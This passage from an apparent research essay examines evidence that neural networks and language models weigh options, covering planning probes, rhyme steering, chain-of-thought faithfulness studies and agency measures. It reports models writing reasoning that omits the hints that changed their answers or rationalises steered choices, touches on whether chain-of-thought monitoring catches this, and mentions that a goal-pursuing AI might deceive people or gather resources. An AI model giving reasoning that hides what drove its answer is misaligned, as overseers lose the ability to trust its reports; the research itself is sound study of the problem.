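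AI agents have partly replicated the work of Bush and colleagues. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether such networks form internal plans, but withheld the published results and internet access. On average, the agents recovered 8.3 of the 11 findings into which Du and Chung had divided the original paper. They did best with probes and less well with interventions, and they missed the finding that plans grow from both ends.

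This is weaker support than an independent replication would be, because Chung worked on both papers and the original paper may have been in the training data of the agents' underlying models. But memorization alone probably doesn't explain the result, since other research systems built on the same models recovered less than a fifth of the findings.

### How the network drops one route and keeps another

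Taufeeque and colleagues went beyond probing to work out much of the mechanism in a separately trained DRC network. They found that it stores its plans in groups of activations, which they call path channels, that each stand for a direction. A high value in a "right" channel at some square means that a box on that square will go right. When the researchers erased what these channels had carried over from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the remaining channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. There were more path channels than other channels, but erasing only as many path channels as there were others still reduced the share by 41.3 per cent.

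Learned connections between the channels extend a route one square at a time. If the route takes a box right from one square, the connections add the square to its right. These connections amount to knowledge of where actions lead, which the network learned without being given a model of the game. When a route runs into a wall, the wall produces a negative value. The same connections carry that value back along the route and erase the route, so another can take its place.

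Because of this mechanism, Taufeeque and colleagues could test evaluation by changing values inside the network. In one large puzzle, a route growing back from the target ran into a wall, and the network normally abandoned it and found another that worked. When the researchers changed the negative values at the wall to positive ones, the network kept the bad route and tried to connect it through the wall. They then made the same change in 512 puzzles, at moments when part of a plan was fading next to a negative value. The change stopped the fading in 85 per cent of cases in the channels for distant moves, but in only 49 per cent in the channels for moves coming up soon, where negative values also have other functions.

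This fills much of the gap in the earlier evidence. The network drops a route because of where it leads, and a false signal about where the route leads changes the plan. The network also extends the second route to the target rather than switching to it blindly, so it has represented an outcome for both routes.

If two routes both work, a different mechanism chooses between them. Taufeeque and colleagues built a puzzle in which a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. Both routes appeared in the path channels at first. At the box's square, the "down" and "right" channels then suppressed each other until the slightly stronger one won. When the researchers cut the connections between these two channels, both routes stayed active. So the network holds two options at once, and competition between them determines which one it follows. This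 competition developed within the first 1 per cent of training, and four other networks trained from different random starting points had similar structures.

It is less clear that the contest compares outcomes. The network loses 0.1 points for every step, so a shorter route scores higher. But a route's strength in the path channels doesn't reflect its length. The network normally picks the shorter route only because it finishes building that route first. To show this, Taufeeque and colleagues gave it two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill in. It chose the longer one. When they left three squares on the long route and two on the short one, it chose the short one.

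A tracing machine that worked like this would take whichever branch it finished tracing first, without checking which token was worth more. So the Sokoban network seems to pass the deliberation test when one route works and another doesn't, because it chooses between them based on their predicted outcomes. When both routes work, it takes the first one to connect, without comparing their lengths. This is a useful shortcut, since the first route to connect is usually the shortest.

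Taufeeque and colleagues also describe behaviour they can't yet explain. The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first. This saves steps, but they don't know what determines when it switches. Moving the player by one square can change which plan the network follows, even when this makes no difference to which plan is best. Their analysis covers only DRC networks playing Sokoban. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a network of a different design and in a small version of Pac-Man, but nobody has yet analysed those networks in the same detail.

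## Alternatives inside language models

Suppose a language model receives map 7 as a written description and has to answer "left" or "right". Researchers who look at its activations just before it answers could find three different things. The activations might already predict that the answer will be "left". They might encode that the right branch leads to the 1-point token. Or the model might be comparing that 1 point with the 5 points on the left, so that enough points on the right would have changed its answer.

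Only comparing the options counts as deliberation. Neither of the other findings implies that a model makes this comparison, because even a network that worked like the lookup machine could produce both. Most research on planning in language models has looked for words that a model is about to write, and fewer studies have looked for answers that it could have given but didn't.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

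Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, can complete rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Researchers at Anthropic had guessed that it wrote such lines word by word, without much forethought.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence against this guess. They built a more readable approximation of the network out of features, each of which tends to respond to one concept, and traced what had led to "rabbit". Important steps happened at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The sound at the end of the first line had activated features for words that rhyme with "grab it", including "rabbit" and "habit".

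The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features in Claude itself at the line break, and Claude wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote about a meadow's "verdant green". In the carrot couplet, steering Claude towards "green" worked only at the line break.

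This is strong evidence that Claude's activations can represent a word well before Claude writes it, and that the word shapes the rest of the line. The activations also include "habit" features, which represent a word that Claude didn't write but would have written if "rabbit" had been unavailable.

The experiment is weaker evidence that Claude compared the options. If the two words are options, their outcomes are the lines they would lead to, and nothing in the experiment suggests that Claude worked out a line for "habit" before choosing "rabbit". The mention of a carrot might have made "rabbit" the stronger association, in which case Claude would have picked the candidate with the higher score, much as an image classifier does.

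It is also unclear how common this kind of planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either their approximation missed some of these features or Claude doesn't always plan. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from the successes.

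### Planning one word ahead

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that finding a future word in a model's activations isn't enough to show planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict its later numbers, but the model has nothing to plan. They set two conditions:

- Forward planning: a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word.
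- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write something beforehand that prepares for the word.

For example, a model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and that representation may cause it to write "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" next whether or not it knew the capital, so it meets only the condition for forward planning.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", but the model has to write "an" before it writes the noun that makes "an" correct. The largest model wrote "an" in over 80 per cent of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always wrote "a".

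In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote "a" or "an", and they activated other features that favour "an". When Hanna and Ameisen switched off such features in cases a model had got right, it became less likely to write "an". When they multiplied the features by five in cases it had got wrong, it did much better. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default.

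Another task shows that a model can have the relevant information without using it in time. The models below 14 billion parameters could work out that if there were five dogs and four went away, one remained. But they tended to write "there are 1 dog", because the number didn't influence the verb before it.

The accountant case meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, but it doesn't require alternatives, because the model needs to represent only one noun and choose an article to match. A person who knows what they are going to say also picks the right article without considering other nouns. A model can therefore plan in this sense and still only be reacting by the standard of the deliberation test.

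### Disagreement about couplets

The Qwen-3 models showed much less planning in couplets than Claude did. The largest rhymed correctly about 60 per cent of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line with those from another couplet, the model produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which shows forward planning.

To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from second lines that the model had written with and without this change. They then had the model supply the missing word while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If it had written the altered lines to prepare for that rhyme, it should have produced the rhyme more often when completing them than when completing the unaltered lines. It produced the rhyme about equally often with both kinds of line. The model seems to start the second line with little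 planning and look back for the rhyming sound as the line nears its end.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including some from the Qwen-3 family. They too steered models towards a new rhyme, but to test the resulting lines, they deleted the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, stopped steering, and had the model fill in the missing word. Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", for example, a model might supply "trick". All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, even without the first line to suggest it. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to the original one.

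The difference between the tests may explain part of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen were still steering the model when it supplied the last word, which could have hidden any contribution from the line itself. The results are also compatible if most of the preparation happens in the last few words of a line. Hanna and Ameisen found some features that set up short phrases such as "in the night". In one of the models Maar and colleagues studied, two small components carried much of the information about the rhyme to the second line, and they had a significant effect mostly towards the end of that line.

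Some of this steering may also change a record of earlier text rather than a plan. Maar and colleagues got their most reliable results by altering activations at the last word of the first line, where a model could store the sound of that word and retrieve it later. Whether the steering changes a record or a plan, these experiments switch a model from one rhyme to another without testing whether it ever weighed the two.

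### Traces of paths not taken

Language models can represent alternatives that are interpretations of a text rather than actions the model could take. Someone who reads "After the boy ate the cake" can't yet tell whether the boy ate the cake or whether the cake is the subject of the next clause. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports that features for both readings of such sentences are active at the same time.

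In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of answers that a model could have given but didn't. They trained small language models to find a path through a network of numbered points, given in the prompt as a jumbled list of connections. Each puzzle had two correct paths and a decoy that shared no points with them. In one example, 1–11–8–2 and 1–17–13–2 were both correct. For the puzzles a model solved, the researchers tested whether its activations before it answered contained information about the correct path it didn't give.

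They first compressed these activations into one of a limited set of codes, and did the same for the paths. They then measured how much the codes reveal about each other, a quantity called mutual information:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is how often code a for the activations occurs together with code b for the path, and the sum runs over all pairs of codes. Suppose there are two codes for the activations and two for the path, each occurring half the time. If all four pairings are equally common, knowing one code doesn't help predict the other, and the mutual information is 0. If the codes match in 80 per cent of puzzles, the mutual information is about 0.28 bits, and if they always match, it is 1 bit.

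Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divided the mutual information for the unchosen correct path by that for the decoy. A ratio above 1 means that the activations reveal more about the path that would have worked. They compared standard models, which learn to predict the next token, with models that learn to predict several upcoming tokens at once:

| Training | Short paths, ratio | Short paths, accuracy | Long paths, ratio | Long paths, accuracy |
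|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the models' activations distinguish an unused correct path from a decoy. Because the paths don't overlap, this information can't come only from the models' representation of the path they gave.

The ratios are weaker evidence of how the models use the information. A ratio of 7.60 doesn't mean that a model gives the alternative 7.6 times as much consideration. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say that mutual information is useful for comparisons but isn't a direct measure of planning. It is also averaged over many puzzles, so it can't show what happened in any one.

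A model could produce such a ratio without comparing anything. It could work backwards from the goal and mark every point that leads there, which would include both correct paths and leave out the decoy. It could then answer with whichever path it completed first. The short puzzles offer some support for this, because the activations contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. Both correct paths are equally good answers, so the task gives a model no reason to compare them. The researchers also didn't change the information about the unused path to see whether the answer changed.

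### Sion's four contrasts

In Sion's experiment with Gemma-4-31B, one of the two actions is better, so the model has a reason to compare them. It has to answer without first writing out its options. Because a correct answer doesn't reveal how the model chose, Sion separates three claims: that a model's activations contain information about a possible future, that the model worked out that future, and that the information influenced the choice.

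Sion proposes four contrasts for testing these claims:

- Alternative specificity: change where the unchosen branch leads while keeping the choice the same, and see whether the signal in the activations changes with it.
- Reconstruction resistance: check whether simpler sources, such as the text of the prompt or the choice itself, would be enough to recover the same information.
- Prospective computation: vary how much searching the problem needs and look for matching changes inside the model.
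- Causal intervention: alter the representation of a possible future and see whether the choice changes as predicted.

Sion's experiments test only alternative specificity and reconstruction resistance, so they address whether the information is present but not whether the model uses it.

### Why the first probe failed

Sion originally wanted a probe to identify the last state on the unchosen branch. But in all 300 pilot problems, this was the state with the smallest reward in the prompt, so a program could find it just by reading the numbers. Sion switched to the state two steps along the branch, which the probe had to pick from six candidates.

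The main test used 293 pairs of problems. The two problems in a pair had the same best action but differed in the unchosen branch, and the probe got credit only if it was right about both. It scored 2.0%, while guessing would score about 2.8% (1 in 36). A simple program that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but none of the model's activations, scored 19.5%.

The probe compared Gemma's activations just before the answer with a fixed representation of each candidate's name. Since the probe couldn't detect even states that the prompt named outright, Sion replaced the fixed representations with Gemma's activations from when it processed each name. The score on pairs rose to 0.688, which looks like good evidence that Gemma represents the branch it rejects.

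But each problem had only two states that were two steps along a branch, one on the chosen branch and one on the unchosen. Anyone who can identify the chosen one can find the other by elimination. A program that did this scored 0.818, better than the probe. So the probe's success doesn't show that Gemma had separate information about the unchosen branch.

### The repaired test

Sion then redesigned the problems so that elimination would no longer work. The unchosen branch now split into two routes of equal length, one ending in a reward and the other in a dead end. In the second problem of each pair, the reward and the dead end switched places, while the chosen branch, the best action and the candidates stayed the same.

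In the main version, the swapped rules came after the names of the two candidates in the prompt, so Gemma's activations at those names were identical in both problems. A program that used only those activations and the choice would have to give the same answer for both problems and be right exactly half the time. To do better, the probe would need information from Gemma's activations just before the answer.

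Sion also had to correct the scoring. Sion originally planned to count pairs in which the probe was right on both problems, assuming this would happen by chance in a quarter of pairs. But an uninformative probe that always gives opposite answers to the two problems will be right on both in half of the pairs. In simulations of such a probe, the planned scoring produced a false positive every time. Sion therefore scored each problem separately against a chance level of 0.5.

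The probe scored 0.521. A probe with no information about the unchosen route would score at least this well by chance about 18 per cent of the time (p = 0.18). The probe passed two sensitivity checks, identifying a state on the chosen branch from twelve candidates with 0.886 accuracy and the route that continued that branch with 0.756 accuracy.

These checks make the negative result more informative than the first one, but they don't show that Gemma has no representation of the unchosen route. The 95 per cent interval for the score runs from 0.480 to 0.557, so a small effect remains possible. If the true advantage over guessing were about 0.02, a new test with 600 groups of related problems would have had only about a 35 per cent chance of detecting it, and Sion decided not to run one. The probe also tested only one layer of the network, at one point in the text just before the answer. Gemma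 might hold the information elsewhere, or in a form that this kind of probe can't read.

Another version of the problem suggests that some information is there. When the swapped rules came before the candidates' names, the probe scored 0.703, compared with 0.517 for the best simpler method. Gemma's activations at the names could then differ between the two problems, which may have helped the probe. Sion had not planned this comparison and treats it as a source of hypotheses.

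A more basic difficulty is that Gemma needs only the reward each action leads to in order to compare two actions. It could follow both branches, keep the two rewards and discard the steps in between. Sion's probe would then find nothing, even though Gemma had deliberated.

Sion found that a simple probe could read the gap between the rewards quite accurately, with a score of about 0.93. A comparison would produce a value for this gap. But the prompt states the rewards, so a model could also represent the gap without having worked out which action leads to which reward.

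### Information that a model doesn't use

Language models also keep information they don't need for the current question. Shu (2026), in *Shared relations, specific choices*, gave three small language models facts such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue", then asked about one of the two. In a version with both colours and shapes, the models' activations still reflected how the two colours were paired even when the question was about shapes. In one model, Qwen2.5, this pattern was about equally strong whether or not the question concerned it.

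Shu then changed Qwen2.5's activations by adding a pattern that represented such a pairing. The same pattern, added at the same strength, increased the model's preference for the right answer in one kind of prompt and reduced it in another. Knowing what a pattern represents is therefore not enough to predict how adding it will affect the answer.

### How to show a comparison

To show that a language model compares its options, researchers would need to change its information about the option it doesn't choose and see whether the choice changes accordingly. The Sokoban researchers partly did this when they reversed the signal that a route had hit a wall. In the written version of map 7, researchers could keep the prompt the same and edit the model's activations to encode a higher value for the token on the right.

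If the model is comparing the two branches, raising the value on the right from 1 to 4 should make no difference, because the left is still worth 5. Raising it to 6 should change the answer to "right". If the researchers also lowered the value on the left to 3, a value of 4 on the right should be enough. This pattern would be hard to explain unless the model was comparing the values, because an edit that only pushed it towards the word "right" should not start working exactly when the right branch becomes the better one. Researchers could also swap the labels, so that "left" meant the branch on the right. The same edit should then make the model answer "left".

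This would still not distinguish the tracing machine from the cached-value machine, which also compares two numbers. To tell them apart, researchers would need to change where a branch leads without changing what each token is worth. If they edited the activations so that the right branch ended at the 5-point token and the left branch at a wall, the model should answer "right" if it traces the branches.

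Researchers would have to repeat these edits across many maps and wordings, because Shu's results show that an edit's effect can depend on the prompt. They would also first have to find the activations that represent the outcome of the unchosen branch. Sion's probes have not yet clearly found even the route to that outcome in Gemma.

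## Written reasoning as evidence of weighing options

Sion made Gemma answer with a single letter, but many current models write out their reasoning first. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. On map 7, a model might write that left leads to the 5-point token, that right leads to the 1-point token, and that it will therefore go left. This looks like what the deliberation test asks for. But a programmer could make the lookup machine print the same sentences beside its row for map 7, and language models have learned from a great deal of writing in which people weigh options. The text could have any of three roles:

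- Working: the model compares the options by writing about them, and its choice depends on what it has written.
- Report: the model has compared the options in its activations, and the text describes that comparison.
- Rationalisation: something else has fixed the choice, and the text supplies reasons for it.

A model deliberates if its written reasoning is the working that produces its answer or an accurate report of that working, but a rationalisation is no evidence of deliberation. Lanham and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that a model can write its reasoning before its answer without the reasoning causing the answer, so the order doesn't settle which kind of text it is.

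### Planting a hint

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. When a model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. The rate of mention was often below 20 per cent. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran hint tests on 12 open-weight models. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), these models mentioned the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of cases, and the rate depended more on a model's training than on its size.

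If a hint changes a model's answer and the text presents that answer as simply the best option, the text omits one of the causes. Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for hidden causes in ordinary questions. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, with ten attempts at each question. In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and answered no again. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

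Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model did much worse on one than the other and its errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that kind. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, 13.49 per cent. The rate was 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 per cent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first. In a median of 18 per cent of the unfaithful pairs, the model kept its facts and changed only its argument, so the rephrased question had not simply led it to recall different facts.

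A low rate on this test is weak evidence that the comparison happens in the written reasoning. A model that can identify which place is further south without writing out its reasoning will answer both questions consistently, whatever it writes.

A high rate isn't proof of rationalisation either. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes a middle case, in which a model repeatedly chooses what to consider next as it writes, and hidden information biases those choices towards one answer. Similarly, a person who already wants to go to Spain may keep thinking of reasons to go, but still call off the trip on seeing the price of the flights. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava also argue that a text which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test counted as faithful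 by other measures.

### Hints that take work to use

A model can copy a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, therefore also wrote 131 harder hints for *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). One gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. The model had failed each maths problem ten times out of ten without a hint, so a correct answer meant that it had used the hint.

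METR examined 21,272 runs in which models received hints they couldn't use without writing out the steps. A model plausibly left out both the steps and any mention of the hint in only three of these runs. METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the hints, and that prompt may also have made them more open about using them.

Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They measured how often a model followed a wrong hint without mentioning it, and compared this with how often it chose the same option without a hint. Simple hints raised the rate in every model, by 3 percentage points in two of them and by 38 in GPT-5.5. One harder hint required the model to number the letters from A = 0, add the numbers for two letters and take the remainder after dividing by 4. Hints like this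 raised the rate by at most 5 points. Some models may have ignored the harder hints because they couldn't decode them. But in a further experiment with many kinds of hints, models usually wrote out the decoding even when they could have done it silently.

These results are good evidence that written reasoning contributes to a model's answer when the task is too hard to do without it. But the models were working out what a hint meant, and decoding one hint involves no comparison of options, so the results bear on deliberation only by analogy. If a model chooses well when the choice depends on consequences it can't work out without writing, the text probably helped to produce the choice.

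Models differ in how complicated a choice they can weigh without written reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Redwood Research tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning. GPT-5.5 could handle tasks that take a person roughly three minutes. Many everyday choices take less time than that, so a current model could weigh them without writing anything, and any reasoning it did write might be a report of weighing it had already done or a rationalisation.

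### Editing the written steps

Models sometimes make a mistake in a written step and still give the right answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes this as a sign that they may be using steps they haven't written down. Researchers can test for this by altering the written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning off after each sentence in turn and had the model answer immediately. If the answer stopped changing early, the later sentences probably didn't affect it.

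Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. Gemma 2 9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on school maths problems, 22.3 per cent on exam questions about general knowledge and 40.9 per cent on harder reasoning tasks. They changed numbers in the maths problems and statements in the others, but that alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because when they changed numbers in harder arithmetic, the model followed the error 64.5 per cent of the time.

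Jia and Mu conclude that on easy tasks the model ignores its own reasoning. The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because a model can also reach the right answer by noticing the error inserted into its reasoning and rejecting it, as someone who weighs options carefully would. Jia and Mu used another language model to sort these cases, and it classed from 4 to 89 per cent of them as ignoring the error, depending on its instructions.

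*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses a stricter test, which replaces the content of a reasoning step and checks whether the answer changes to match. This distinguishes a model that uses the step from one that the edit merely disrupts. Of the two models tested, the more capable one depended on its stated steps more consistently, while the weaker one's answers stopped depending on them as the tasks got harder. A difficult task therefore doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning affects the answer, because the model must also be able to use it. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) likewise reports that larger models follow their written steps more.

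Researchers could also edit a model's text, as suggested earlier for its activations on map 7. They could let the model write down where each branch leads, remove the map so that it can't check again, and then change the points written for the right branch. If the model went right only when the edited text gave that branch the higher number, the experiment would show that it can choose by comparing what it has written. It might still choose without relying on its writing when it can see the map.

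Edits and hints test different properties, and a model can pass one test and fail the other. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a text necessary if changing it changes the answer, and notes that a necessary text can still omit information that matters. For deliberation, necessity matters more than completeness. A shopper who compares two phones on price and battery life has deliberated, even if an advert she has forgotten also influenced her.

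### Reading the choice before the reasoning starts

A model's written reasoning might seem to be for show if researchers can read its choice from its activations before it writes anything. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could do this when a model chose between calling a tool, such as a weather service, and replying without one. They trained probes to predict the choice from the activations of two small reasoning models, using two sets of requests. Just before the first word of reasoning, the probes scored above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and request set, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These early predictions matched the predictions at the end of the reasoning more than 80 per cent of the time.

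The researchers then pushed the models' activations towards or away from calling a tool. The strongest push reversed between 11 and 79 per cent of choices, depending on the model, the requests and the direction, while a push in an unrelated direction reversed none. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool available set the volume. Without the push, the model explained that it couldn't play music, but when pushed towards calling the tool, it argued for setting the volume to 100 and did so.

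The reasoning about the volume is clearly a rationalisation, but the researchers induced it. They kept pushing while the model wrote, so the experiment doesn't show that an unaltered model makes its choice before writing and then doesn't revise it. One of the models was also easier to push when it reasoned than when it answered directly. This fits the idea of nudged reasoning, since a longer text gives a bias more chances to affect the answer.

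A choice may also be readable just because the request was easy. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared probes with a second language model that tried to tell from the text so far which answer the first model had settled on. On fairly easy exam questions, the probes were accurate almost from the start, and the second model caught up only later. On graduate-level science questions, the two improved more or less together. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS 120B, the gaps differed less, at 0.435 and 0.227. Models changed course in their text almost only in responses where the probes also found a large shift, so these changes seem to be more than a habit of style.

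*Why2Speak* (2026) reports that a model's choice formed late in its reasoning. Three-quarters of the way through, a probe predicted the decision with scores of 0.64 to 0.68, hardly better than the 0.631 scored by a method that used only the text of the problem. At the end of the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976. We would expect this if the written reasoning helped produce the decision, although the probe might have missed an earlier decision stored in another form.

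Even a successful probe may not be detecting a decision. When a model discusses several candidates, its activations just before it names one must contain the information needed to write that name. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained probes on activations from just before a model first named a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probes identified the candidate about to be named 96.6 per cent of the time, but the final answer only 22.1 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. With a different model, task and kind of probe, the final answer was easier to decode than the candidate about to be named. This concern applies less to Esakkiraja and colleagues' earliest probes, because the models hadn't yet begun to discuss anything.

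If a probe finds that a model's choice is settled before its written reasoning starts, that is evidence against the model having weighed the options in the text. But the model may have compared them silently while reading the prompt, and the text could be an accurate report of that comparison. To tell a report from a rationalisation, researchers would need to find the silent comparison itself, which they haven't yet done in language models.

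### A character who deliberates

Suppose someone asks a model for a story about Mara, a ship's captain who can take a dangerous strait or wait a day for better weather. The model writes that taking the strait would save a day but she might lose the ship, so she decides to wait. The text contains two options, their outcomes and a choice, but Mara is fictional and the model doesn't face that choice itself.

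Researchers could edit the story to test whether the comparison affected what the model wrote next. If they make the strait calm and the model then has Mara sail, the merits on the page determined the continuation. If the user had asked for a story that ends in a shipwreck, Mara would probably sail in any weather, and her reasons would be a rationalisation of the plot.

When a model writes a story about a captain deciding whether to sail or wait, comparing the captain's options may affect what it writes, but the model isn't thereby deliberating about its own action. Its own options are the sentences it could write. To deliberate about those, it would have to compare their effects on the story, such as making it tense or dull. A novelist can do both, by working out what a cautious captain would do and then deciding that a shipwreck would make a better book.

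If software steered a real ship according to Mara's decisions, her options would correspond to things the ship can do, and the comparison in the text would determine which of them happens. It seems right to count the model and the software together as deliberating in that case. Someone could object that the model still represents the options as Mara's rather than its own, but if that disqualified the system, replacing "Mara" with "I" throughout the text could make it pass the test without changing how it steers. A chat assistant is arguably also a character that developers have trained a model to write, and this is no reason to dismiss its reasoning if the reasoning controls which commands it issues.

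### Search programs built around a model

Tree of Thoughts, a method that Yao and colleagues published in 2023, puts the comparison in a separate program. The program asks a language model for several possible next steps, gets a rating for each, keeps the best and repeats. Suppose the task is to make 24 from 2, 3, 4 and 5, using each number once, and the model proposes starting with either 5 − 4 or 3 + 4. Starting with 5 − 4 leaves 1, 2 and 3, which can't make more than 9. Starting with 3 + 4 leaves 2, 5 and 7, and 2 × (5 + 7) is 24. The program therefore drops 5 − 4 and continues from 3 + 4.

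In the original method, the language model also supplies the ratings when the program prompts it, but ordinary code could do this by trying all the remaining sums. With that change, no single part deliberates about the first step. The model lists steps without choosing between them. The scoring code works out where a step leads, but evaluates only one step at a time. The program that picks the highest rating receives only numbers, much like the cached-value machine. Together, these parts represent two options, predict where each leads and act on the comparison, so the whole system passes the test. It would pass even if a random generator replaced the language model, though it would need far more proposals.

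The evidence of deliberation here is much better than for a chain of thought, because anyone can read the comparison in the program. If you swap the two ratings, the program will continue from 5 − 4. The ratings have to be predictions, because the triviality objection would apply again if they scored how natural a step looks.

The model can still largely determine the outcome by what it proposes. If it offers one sensible step and four hopeless ones, the program will compare all five and pick the one the model had in effect already chosen. Researchers could find out how much the comparison contributes by checking how often the program picks something other than the model's first proposal.

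## Measures of agency used in alignment research

A program like Tree of Thoughts compares its options in a way that anyone can read. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, mostly study systems that they can't read this way. They want to know how strongly a system pursues a goal, because one that competently pursues the wrong goal might deceive people or gather resources to achieve it. They have developed several ways to measure this, most of which don't require the system to represent any options.

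### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They compare two explanations of what a system does. A device follows a rule that leads straight from its situation to an action. An agent has a goal and usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. If an observer starts by thinking these equally likely, then after watching the system:

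P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each term on the right is an average over many possible goals or rules.

Orseau and colleagues tested whether the movements of a triangle on a grid with four coloured balloons were better explained by a goal, which would make it an agent, or by a rule, which would make it a device. The possible goals were the balloons, and the possible rules determined the next move from the last move and whatever was in front of the triangle. A triangle that ran in circles was classified as a device, and one that went straight to a balloon was classified as an agent at odds of about 940 to 1. Another triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, but the odds that it was an agent were still nearly 100,000 to 1. That balloon was hard to reach, so even an inefficient route to it was difficult to explain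 by a simple rule.

The same method can score the machines at the junction. Suppose the agent hypothesis is that a machine wants the more valuable token but makes mistakes at some unknown rate, and the device hypothesis is that it follows a table with an unknown entry for each map. The observer sees one turn on each of the twenty maps, all towards the 5-point token. Under the device hypothesis, each turn has a probability of one half, so the whole sequence has a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Under the agent hypothesis, the sequence has a probability of 1 in 21 if every error rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely at the start. The sequence is therefore about 50,000 times as likely under the agent hypothesis as under the device hypothesis.

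All three machines get this result, including the lookup machine, which follows a table. The calculation shows which description better predicts the behaviour, but that description may not be true of the mechanism. Only the observer, not the machine, has to work out which branch is better on each map.

Orseau and colleagues seem content to count a system as an agent even if it doesn't deliberate over options. They point out that the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo plays well without searching ahead, and that "it wants to win" is a far simpler description of the network than a list of its internal numbers. They consider a thermostat a borderline case because "keep the room near this temperature" and "heat when the room is colder than this" are about equally simple.

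In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two objections to the method. First, in very simple settings, a goal can't shorten a description that is already short. At the junction, an observer who sees a single turn on a single map gets exactly even odds. Second, the method relies only on what a system actually does, so it may classify a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe as an agent that wants to stop the water.

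### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they produce a score. They take a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and measure how well it predicts a system's actions. To get predictions from it, they assume that the system achieves some average level of utility and otherwise acts as randomly as possible. "Maximum entropy" refers to this randomness. For a single choice, the predicted probability of action a in situation s is:

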